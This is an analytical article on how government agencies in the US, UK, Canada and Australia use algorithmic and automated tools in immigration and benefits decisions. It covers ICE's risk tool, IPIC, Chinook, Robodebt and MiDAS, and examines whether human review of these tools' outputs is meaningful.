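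Hausman found that after the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool's recommendation and ordered a release. An officer who wanted to release someone had to justify it in writing, and the decision was less likely to stand.

Judges behave very differently from ICE officers, who almost never override a recommendation to detain. In Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study, judges rejected 57% of the recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of the recommendations against it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials so rarely override a recommendation to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

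The officers may have been obeying their employer more than deferring to a machine. They could have taken the missing release option as a sign of what the new administration wanted, and a memo might have had the same effect. Hausman treats the software change as a policy decision. However, people can read and challenge a memo, while a change to a drop-down list may go unnoticed. According to The Intercept, Reuters reported the removal of the release option in 2018.

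Hausman can't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from that of changes to the flight-risk scores, and the cut in referrals complicates the analysis further. All the changes were part of the new software, so this has little bearing on whether the software reduced releases. But it matters for reversing the effect, because restoring the release option alone might not bring releases back to 10%. The records also lack demographic information, so Hausman could not check whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

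A lawsuit filed in New York in 2020 used the release figures to question whether officers were judging cases individually. According to The Intercept, the plaintiffs argued that more of the people the local office arrested after 2017 qualified for release, so releases should have risen if the office had applied its own criteria.

### What a rejection costs at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which suggests what its immigration enforcement staff should do next. The public knows about it mostly through documents that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law. These documents describe in some detail the options caseworkers see on screen.

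IPIC searches immigration records using "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions and proposes an action for staff to consider. A hypothetical rule might find people who have no permission to stay, no outstanding appeal and a valid passport, and suggest that a caseworker consider returning them to their home country. Managers can narrow the results, which appear in order of priority. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

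The Home Office set out its position on IPIC in a freedom of information dispute, which the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for information rights, decided in its *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that caseworkers always make the final decision, and that there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, though it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the core casework systems.

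If that is right, IPIC stays outside the system of record, unlike the Texas food-assistance bot, because a person has to copy each action into that system. This gives staff a second chance to notice a mistake. But someone copying an accepted action may enter the data without reconsidering the case, particularly if a colleague accepted the action.

*Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year seeking the documents, points out that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with backlogs and demanding targets will find it easier to accept recommendations than to examine them.

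Research on police suggests that this kind of paperwork affects decisions. Hausman cites a study of the New York City Police Department, where officers made fewer street stops after the department began requiring more documentation for them, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. Having to explain themselves seems to have discouraged officers from making poorly justified stops. At the Home Office, the extra work falls on officials who decide that an enforcement action is not appropriate.

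The manuals alone can't show that rejecting is more work overall. Suppose explaining a rejection takes three minutes, but accepting a recommendation leads to ten minutes of data entry and further casework. An official who wanted to do less work would then reject everything. But if her manager counts completed actions, only accepting gives her something to report. A Home Office team could therefore put pressure on staff to accept recommendations even without a target for acceptances. Finding out would require data on how often staff reject recommendations, how long they spend on each and what their managers measure.

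The Home Office and the campaigners also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training materials to returns, immigration bail conditions, and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens could stay after Brexit. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff do not use it to decide on bail conditions or removal directions, the formal instructions for sending someone out of the country. It said the tool only identifies which case a caseworker should work on next.

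Part of this disagreement may be about wording. A tool can suggest that a caseworker consider a person for return without recommending the legal order that removes him. The Home Office also insisted that it had answered the literal question, and said the decisions the requester had listed did not cover all of its immigration casework. For someone on the list, the distinction may matter less than whether the caseworker opens his file this month or in three years.

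Mistakes in the underlying records also make oversight harder. Privacy International reports thousands of cases in which immigration records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. In Allegheny County, workers could catch the scoring fault because the correct family history was still in the files, but a Home Office caseworker who checks a recommendation against a record with the wrong immigration status will find that the two agree. The Home Office says it checks its data and business rules every year using random samples. These checks may find some of the errors but will miss many individual ones.

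The regulator accepted the Home Office's explanation in November 2024, including its statement that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. The dispute was over whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. The regulator read the unredacted guides and agreed that publishing them might help people evade immigration controls. The guides describe what staff are supposed to do, so they are weak evidence of how carefully staff review recommendations in practice.

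The same regulator now has to consider a data protection complaint that Privacy International filed on 18 August 2025. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may therefore be solely automated, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. It also objects to how little the Home Office tells migrants about how their data is processed.

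The complaint also covers a tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person must wear the tag. Home Office staff used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. That is about 21 a day, which could mean quick or slow reviews depending on how many staff shared the work.

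Privacy International has asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating, and the group's page on the complaint shows no ruling. In response to an earlier complaint from the group, the regulator formally warned the Home Office about the GPS tagging of migrants. The regulator would have to apply the older wording about "solely" automated processing in any ruling on decisions from before February 2026.

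### Choosing whom to examine

In 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The model helps pick claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the outcome of a selected case.

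The assurance may be true, but it only covers what happens after selection. Staff can decide that a selected claim is correct, but by then the claimant has already gone through the review. Staff also have no opportunity to correct a claim that the model did not select. An override rate can't measure either effect, because the model's output does not include a recommendation on whether the claim is correct.

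Suppose there are 1,000 older and 1,000 younger claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. The model selects 300 older and 100 younger claimants for review, and within each group its choices are no better than chance. Staff then review every selected claim perfectly. They find 30 errors among the older claimants and 10 among the younger ones, and they find nothing wrong with the claims of the other 270 older and 90 younger people. Older claimants are three times as likely to be reviewed and to have an error corrected, although no official has treated anyone unfairly.

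This could also affect later versions of the model. If its developers treated every unreviewed claim as correct, their data would show errors in 3% of older people's claims and 1% of younger people's. A model trained on these records would learn that older people are riskier, and all the evidence would come from reviews by careful staff.

The example is invented, but the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A difference in flagging rates does not prove discrimination, since the rate of errors in claims may also differ between groups. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample of claims from each group, including claims the model did not flag.

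Critics of the reviews often cite another figure, that only 21% of them find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes it to the Administrative Fairness Lab's research but doesn't say what period it covers, how many reviews it is based on or whether the errors include underpayments. The article presents it as a figure for reviews in general, so it doesn't measure the new model's accuracy, though it could serve as a rough baseline for the trial.

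If the figure is right, 79 out of 100 people reviewed were receiving the correct amount. Whether that is a poor result depends on how common errors are. If 20% of all claims contain an error, selecting claims at random would work almost as well. If only 5% do, the department's selection finds about four times as many errors as random selection would, but most of the people it reviews were still receiving the correct amount.

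The DWP says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. This supports the case for the programme, but the department does not attribute the savings to the new model. Dame Sarah Healey, its most senior civil servant, says the trial will operate under existing safeguards and equality standards, and the department will consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

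Claimants will find it hard to check any of this for themselves. The DWP says some of the model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system. A claimant who loses money after a review can dispute the official's reasons for changing the payment, but may never learn why the department chose to examine that claim.

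## Canada's immigration record and the tools around it

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more about the software around its case files than the Home Office has, and lawyers for refused applicants have brought out further details in court. IRCC keeps its files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS). *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), an IRCC briefing for a parliamentary committee, calls GCMS the department's "system of record" and says that officers must enter every decision there.

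Three kinds of software are used with these files, and people often confuse them. IRCC notes that several court decisions have linked its spreadsheet tool, Chinook, to artificial intelligence, although it has repeatedly said that Chinook contains no AI.

| Tool | What it does with an application | AI involved? | The department's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | Displays GCMS data in a spreadsheet and helps officers prepare notes | No | It neither makes nor recommends decisions |
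| Triage models | Sort applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones | Yes, machine learning produced some of the rules | They never refuse an application or recommend refusing it |
| Generative AI | Produces summaries, among other text | Yes | Officers may not use it to decide an application |

### How the department sorts a visa application

Suppose a woman in Mumbai applies online to visit her sister in Toronto. IRCC must decide whether she is eligible, which includes whether she is likely to leave Canada when her visit ends, and whether she is admissible, which involves security and criminal checks.

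Visitor visa applications to Canada go through a triage model first. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using these models in 2018 for applications from China and India, and added one for all other countries in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), its briefing note for the immigration minister.

Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* uses documents released under access to information law to describe how the department built the model for China. Officers in Beijing wrote one set of rules using statistics and past cases. Software then produced another set by searching old applications for combinations of facts that reliably led to the same outcome. For example, if officers had approved 98% of past applicants who had visited Canada before, left on time and had a steady job, the software could create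 a rule that treats anyone who meets all three conditions as eligible.

That rule is a made-up example, because the department keeps the real ones secret to prevent fraud. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules, and the system can't create or apply new ones by itself.

If the application counts as routine, the model approves its eligibility automatically. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, as IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains. If the application isn't routine, an officer assesses all of it. For visitor records, which are for people already in Canada, IRCC says the officer can also overturn the model's approval.

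In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, IRCC says that its automated tools do not make or alter decisions. Its own website contradicts this by describing tools that decide to approve all or part of an application, which Canadian immigration law allows electronic systems to do. If the model finds the woman from Mumbai eligible and the officer does not change that finding, software has decided that part of her case. Software alone approves some electronic travel authorisations, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada.

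The department makes a firmer promise about refusals, which is that none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. The model therefore can't turn the woman away by itself, but it can still affect how long she waits and how closely an officer examines her file. Because the software learned from officers' past decisions, a group that officers used to refuse more often, fairly or not, will tend to get fewer automatic approvals. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, so even a small difference in who gets the faster route affects many people.

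### Approval rates and risk tiers

The early models sorted applications into risk tiers. Eligibility was approved automatically for the lowest-risk tier, and an officer reviewed applications in the medium- and high-risk tiers. Meurrens Law presents approval rates by tier from the system's launch to 28 January 2020. Rates like these can show how well the tiers predict officers' decisions, but not whether the tiers influence officers.

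As with the two hypothetical offices, nobody knows what the officers would have decided without the tool. If they approve 500 of 1,000 high-risk applications, they might have approved the same 500 without any model, or they might have approved 650. We would expect a large gap in approval rates between tiers from any software that learned to predict officers' decisions, even if no officer ever saw its output. The lowest tier is even less informative, because the model itself has already approved eligibility there.

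The tier may influence an officer even if she doesn't see it. If an application reaches her for a full review, she can infer that the model didn't classify it as routine. IRCC teaches officers that this is no reason to refuse. The training is sensible, but Green found in the research on automation bias that training reduces the problem without removing it.

The department could test for this by mixing a random sample of routine applications into the queue for full review, without telling officers which ones they were. If officers refused many people whom the model would have approved, either the model was too lenient or officers had become suspicious of everything in that queue. Showing the model's result to a different random group of officers would help distinguish these explanations. IRCC already compares the tools' results with applications that receive a full human review. That comparison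 can show whether the model approves the right people, but not whether officers refuse others because the model did not approve them.

### The officer's spreadsheet

If the woman's application needs a full review, the officer may read much of it in Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel. The department developed Chinook in 2018 because GCMS can be slow and spreads the information over several screens. Chinook puts it in a spreadsheet, where an officer can look at many applications at once. According to the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), one module arranges facts such as age and marital status in columns. In another, the officer makes the decision and can choose ready-made reasons for refusal and adapt them to the applicant.

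In December 2020, the department studied a sample of overseas offices and found that Chinook improved efficiency by 18% to 30%. An officer who used to finish 20 applications a day might finish about 24 to 26. IRCC attributes the gain to less time lost to slow systems and shorter reviews of each application, but also says the reviews are no less thorough. Both claims could be true if officers used to spend much of their day waiting for screens to load. To check, the department would have to measure how often officers overlooked important evidence with Chinook and without it.

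Officers who open Chinook see a notice that it does not replace reading the documents, according to an affidavit that Meurrens Law quotes. The notice also instructs them to write an individual note if the generated refusal notes don't reflect their reasons. The standard reasons are still the quickest to give. A hurried officer may choose the sentence closest to her view, and the applicant must then answer an objection the officer didn't quite have.

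Chinook can also display flags based on keywords and risk indicators that officers submit. These may point to a suspected pattern of fraud or to something that needs quick attention, such as a wedding. IRCC does not track their use globally. But any flag on an application appears in its GCMS notes, so the department could count how often officers refuse flagged applicants, though that count would have the same weakness as the approval rates by tier.

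Machine learning can affect these flags even though Chinook itself doesn't use it. Since 2023, IRCC has used the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud and finds new applications that match them. IRCC says officers deciding applications don't receive the tool's output directly. Staff in a separate risk unit decide whether to investigate a match, and pass on what they find. But evidence before the Federal Court indicated that patterns from the tool can also become approved risk indicators in Chinook, after a process meant to remove bias. An officer could therefore act on a pattern without knowing that machine learning found it.

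IRCC told the parliamentary committee that it expected to finish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the government's standard questionnaire on a system's risks, for its spreadsheet tool Chinook in autumn 2023. IRCC's undated list of tools still marks that assessment as in progress.

### Five rulings on Chinook

Refused applicants can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, the judge asks whether the decision was reasonable, meaning that the officer's reasons are logical and fit the evidence and the law. The judge can also consider whether the process was fair, but doesn't decide whether the applicant deserves a visa. If the applicant wins, a different officer normally decides the application again.

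In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada argued that AI had decided his case through Chinook. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which IRCC denies, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the court should review whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. To do otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance", and he found the refusal reasonable. IRCC now cites the ruling as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant.

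Judges can apply Brown's test without understanding the software, but the test can't detect a tool's influence in a borderline case. Suppose a business plan is promising but thin, so that a careful officer could reasonably approve or refuse it. If a flag in the spreadsheet leads her to refuse, she can still write sensible reasons about the plan's weaknesses, and the refusal is legally reasonable even though the flag decided the case.

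Afzal Raja, who had run a restaurant in Iran for 30 years and planned to open one in Ontario, made a similar complaint about Chinook, arguing that it let officers process applications too quickly to assess them properly. In the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Ahmed answered that Raja had no evidence connecting the tool to any unfairness in his own case. The officer had wrongly written that Raja wasn't listed as a director of his company, but Ahmed considered the mistake minor because the officer had other grounds for the refusal. Such a mistake could come from relying on a summary or from reading the original too quickly.

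In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed an officer's decision to refuse Farshid Safarian, an engineer who wanted to study for an MBA. The officer doubted his plan partly because his employer had promised him a higher position without mentioning a higher salary. Justice Grammond noted that the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that judges saw repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. He didn't object to stock sentences in themselves, but he needed to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts. He found the reasons "devoid of logic" and cancelled the refusal.

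At the hearing, the minister's lawyer made a better argument, that the degree might not change Safarian's job because the job duties in his CV appeared almost word for word in his employer's letter. Grammond refused to consider this because the officer hadn't written it down. So if an officer picks a stock sentence that doesn't match her real reason, the government can't justify the decision by supplying the real one later.

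Five days after that ruling, Grammond decided the case of Kimia Khosravi, who had left engineering for tourism and wanted a hotel management diploma so she could run a resort on family land. The officer had dismissed her plan in three stock sentences, including one that called the course redundant. In the Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Grammond cancelled the refusal. He wrote that the officer seemed to have taken a few facts and ticked the matching boxes, and so had missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that if such a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

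Fatemah Mehrara also won her case, in October 2024. She had studied chemical engineering and run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she wanted a management degree to help her start again. The officer did not see this as a logical progression. Justice Battista found that the officer had not explained why she rejected Mehrara's detailed evidence.

Battista was less receptive to Mehrara's arguments about Chinook. Her lawyers claimed that it had bound the officer's discretion, partly because the officer had so little time for each file. He called the claim speculative because their estimate of the time rested on untested assumptions and the government disputed it. They also wanted the Federal Court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence. Battista kept the presumption but added that it should not be hard to rebut when an officer's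 reasons ignore important evidence.

Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara all won their cases because of what the officers had written, and no judge found that Chinook had caused the errors. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude that an applicant must connect Chinook to a specific error, since a general objection to the tool is not enough.

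### Working material deleted every day

Applicants struggle to make that connection because the department doesn't keep what Chinook produces. IRCC says Chinook stores no client information because the department doesn't want to create another database of personal data. The missing spreadsheets had already come up in *Ocran*, a 2022 study permit case. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, the court decided that case on other grounds and left open whether the record was deficient without them.

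To prove that Chinook had given the officer a truncated view, Khosravi would have needed evidence of what the officer saw. A copy of the spreadsheet could have shown whether it included her reasons for changing career, or only her old degrees and current job. The officer's working notes, which a user manual compares to post-it notes, might have shown what the officer noticed before choosing the stock sentences. A record of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would have been stronger evidence. Under the department's usual practice, the spreadsheet and the working notes would have been gone within a day.

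Mehrara's lawyers did not file the usual motion to make the government produce documents, because they thought there was nothing left to produce. Battista considered the point anyway. He accepted that, apart from the working notes, everything in the spreadsheet was also in GCMS. But GCMS can only show what information the department held, not how much of it the officer had in front of her when she decided.

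Battista thought that working notes record passing thoughts that the officer's final reasons replace, and that courts could not function if they had to examine every such thought. The officer testified that she didn't know what risk indicators were, and the GCMS entry for them in Mehrara's file was "N/A". Battista also held that the missing material was irrelevant because nothing connected Chinook to the error in the officer's reasons. That argument is somewhat circular, since the deleted material is where evidence of a connection would most likely have been. Mehrara could win without that material because the officer's reasons were so poor, but an applicant whose refusal came with plausible reasons could not.

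Battista limited his ruling, writing that the record might be incomplete in other cases, particularly where an application carries risk indicators. He wrote that the department's "systematic daily deletion" of such material "may not reflect best practice", and that the duty to justify the use of public power would be hollow if nobody had a basic understanding of how officials use it. But he did not order the department to keep anything. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the ruling from Administrative Law Matters, describes what applicants are entitled to know about the use of AI as "not much at all".

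In a 2021 pilot for people sponsoring their spouses, a triage model produced reports for officers to use when deciding eligibility. According to Meurrens Law, the department also purges these reports after use.

### A scientist refused over duties she never performed

In February 2026, the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to the refusal letter, her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never performed or claimed to have performed. The immigration lawyer Deidre Powell relays the case in *When AI gets it wrong* (2026) from the Toronto Star, which broke the story.

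The letter contained a notice that the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and believed it matched his client. He requested reconsideration, and the department reopened her file.

Powell reports no explanation from the department of how the wrong duties got into the letter. A language model may have invented them, or the text may have described somebody else. The department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. The minister's briefing note, from the same month as the refusal, contains a similar ban. But in it IRCC also lists creating summaries among its uses of generative AI, and announces an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis.

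These statements are consistent only if summarising an application is separate from deciding it. In its AI strategy, IRCC does classify summaries as low-risk administrative work outside the decision-making process, though it also says it has internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing. Adé's case suggests that this classification is wrong. The stated reason for refusing her was the mismatch in duties. If the software produced the false description, a correct one would have removed that reason, so the software determined the outcome even though it recommended nothing.

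The officer missed a mistake that anyone could have spotted by comparing the letter with the application. Gosciak and colleagues saw something similar when caseworkers accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to easy questions. One refusal can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a statement that an officer verified the text is weak evidence that she compared it with the file.

Adé could also see the error immediately, because she knew her own job and the letter described the wrong one. If a generated summary had left out one of her reference letters, the officer might have refused her for insufficient evidence, and she would have had little reason to suspect the software. The notice also helped, because without it her lawyer would probably have blamed a careless officer, but applicants can't count on getting one. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who supplied a 1,105-page affidavit on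 Chinook and related tools in Mehrara's case, has been investigating the department's tools with Mehrara's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed. He says in Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* that they extended their work to generative AI after finding that the department disclosed its use in some circumstances but not in others.

### A quotation from a ruling that does not exist

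A false statement in an official decision does not prove that anyone used AI. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board, a tribunal, took away the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The government had learned that he had been convicted in Hungary of harassing his former partner. He said he hadn't known about the conviction and that the Hungarian police force he once worked for had invented the charges.

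Canada can't grant refugee status to someone who committed a serious non-political crime before arriving, so the adjudicator had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. The adjudicator quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation did not appear in any of the court's rulings. According to *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026), he called it "completely unclear" how the citation had come about. He also found other errors and sent the case back to the tribunal.

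Nobody established that the adjudicator used AI, and the question never came up in the proceedings. AI use is an obvious possibility because language models are known to invent quotations from court rulings. But the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach he didn't believe an AI tool was involved. He thinks the adjudicator carelessly misread the large volume of case law the government had supplied. The Board says it directs its members not to use AI in their adjudicative work, including writing decisions, but that doesn't prove this member complied.

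The adjudicator had settled the central question in the case with a quotation from a ruling that did not exist. That undermined the decision whether a person or a machine had made it up, so Ivanyi did not need to find out which. Grant said he would have overlooked a forgotten citation to a real ruling, or an accurate paraphrase without a citation.

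## Inquiries and judgments where a computer match became the decision

In *Horvath*, a judge could search his own court's rulings for the quotation and find that it wasn't there. An error is harder to notice when a computer produces it by comparing two government databases, because it looks like any other entry in the file. Investigations in Australia and Michigan and a court case in South Africa show that agencies cut off benefits or demanded money because of a computer match or a fixed rule.

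Most of these systems compared figures, looked people up in databases and applied fixed rules rather than using machine learning, so they reveal little about how often an AI model makes mistakes. They are more useful for studying what happens after a tool produces its output. An agency that buys an AI model must also decide whether an official checks the output before acting on it, and whether the person affected can correct it.

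### How Robodebt created debts

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department took a person's annual income figure from the tax office, averaged it across the year, and compared the average with the income they had declared for each fortnight on benefits, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains. If the average was higher, the department could claim that the person had been hiding income.

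In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and receives benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Her benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| January to June (13 fortnights) | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
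| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Both of the government's records about her are accurate. She earned A$26,000 that year and nothing while on benefits. The false income comes entirely from dividing the annual figure by 26, so the department could have checked both databases and found no errors.

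People mostly claim benefits when they are earning least, which is when averaging is most likely to overstate their income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the later inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed many recipients had stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

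The law required the department to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It concluded that the scheme's early automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". An official checking the mismatch in our example could have asked the employer when the woman had worked there, and the department had the power to demand documents showing this. Instead, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, recipients had to disprove the debts, often by finding payslips and bank statements from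 several years earlier. Joel Townsend of Monash Law Clinics told LSJ that this effectively shifted the burden of proof from the benefits agency to the people it paid.

Shifting the burden of proof to recipients made the scheme's errors much more likely to last. A false debt that the agency has to prove survives only if the agency's evidence is also wrong. When the recipient has to disprove it, the debt also survives if she has lost her payslips, cannot get through to the agency or gives up, without any official having to believe that she owes the money.

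The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the law blog barnoldlaw, quotes the commission as writing that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office, which is supposed to investigate unfair treatment by federal agencies.

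The commission blamed automation, careless design and officials who suppressed concerns. Putting a person back into the process might therefore not have been enough, and evidence from Michigan supports that doubt.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system mentioned earlier, flagged claims as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015. It resolved some of these cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The state later reviewed both kinds, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

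| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These figures are more complete than the 93% error rate mentioned earlier, which comes from a partial review in 2016 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

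Investigators may have cut the error rate in half, but nobody assigned the cases at random. If the cases that went to investigators had stronger evidence of fraud from the start, more of those findings would have survived the review even if the investigators had added nothing.

The comparison could also understate how much investigators helped, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty and left out anyone an investigator had cleared. For example, investigators might receive 1,000 flagged claims, 720 of them from innocent people, then clear 500 of those people and penalise everyone else. The review would find that 220 of the 500 penalties were wrong and report an error rate of 44%. It would not count the 500 people the investigators had correctly cleared.

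The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant did nothing wrong. Telling an honest mistake from fraud requires judging what the claimant knew and intended, and a mismatch between two figures is poor evidence of that.

Even with these caveats, 44% is a terrible result for findings that a person was supposed to check. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

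This is nearly the same mistake as Robodebt's. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine in which she had no work. An investigator who accepted averaging would redo the calculation, get the same answer and confirm the fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging, and Michigan's reviewers then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to supply one, so some of the reversals may have cleared people who had worked while claiming benefits.

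In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. A phone call before the penalty might have prevented those errors. But in the averaging cases, an investigator who trusted the method would still have made the error, however careful they were.

Northern Express, a Michigan paper, reports that a claimant named Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, while the state wanted her earnings for each week. She divided each payment in two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and because the figures didn't match, MiDAS made a fraud finding against her without human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned what had caused the accusation only at the end. An official who compared both sets of figures with her pay dates could probably have found the cause in a few minutes.

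The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It wrote that change into the settlement of a federal lawsuit, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### An official in every case, but not at the right step

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people who receive unemployment benefits collect demerits if they fail to apply for jobs, attend appointments or complete other required tasks. Those who keep failing enter the "Penalty Zone", where after a third failure they lose their payment for four weeks and have to apply again.

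Before the computer system cancels a payment, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse for failing to comply. If the official rejects the excuse and records the failure in the system, it cancels the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how this arrangement became unlawful.

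The law originally said that the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancelling was an appropriate response to the failure. For example, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment without a good excuse but turn up the same afternoon. But neither the software nor the officials' practice changed. Officials recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment, so nobody used the discretion that the law had given them.

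This led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people by July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service. These figures don't show where the disparity arose, because they leave out how many First Nations people had already reached the Penalty Zone. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

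An official took part in each of these decisions and may have considered the person's excuse carefully. Her judgment affected the outcome, because the payment would have continued if she had accepted the excuse. But she decided only whether the person had an excuse, and the law also required someone to decide whether the person should lose their income. An auditor who checked only that a named official had acted in each case would have found nothing wrong.

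The mistake began while the government was drafting the amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which sets the policy, believed the new wording would merely support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was critically important. The two agencies discussed the draft four days later, and DEWR noted afterwards that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work.

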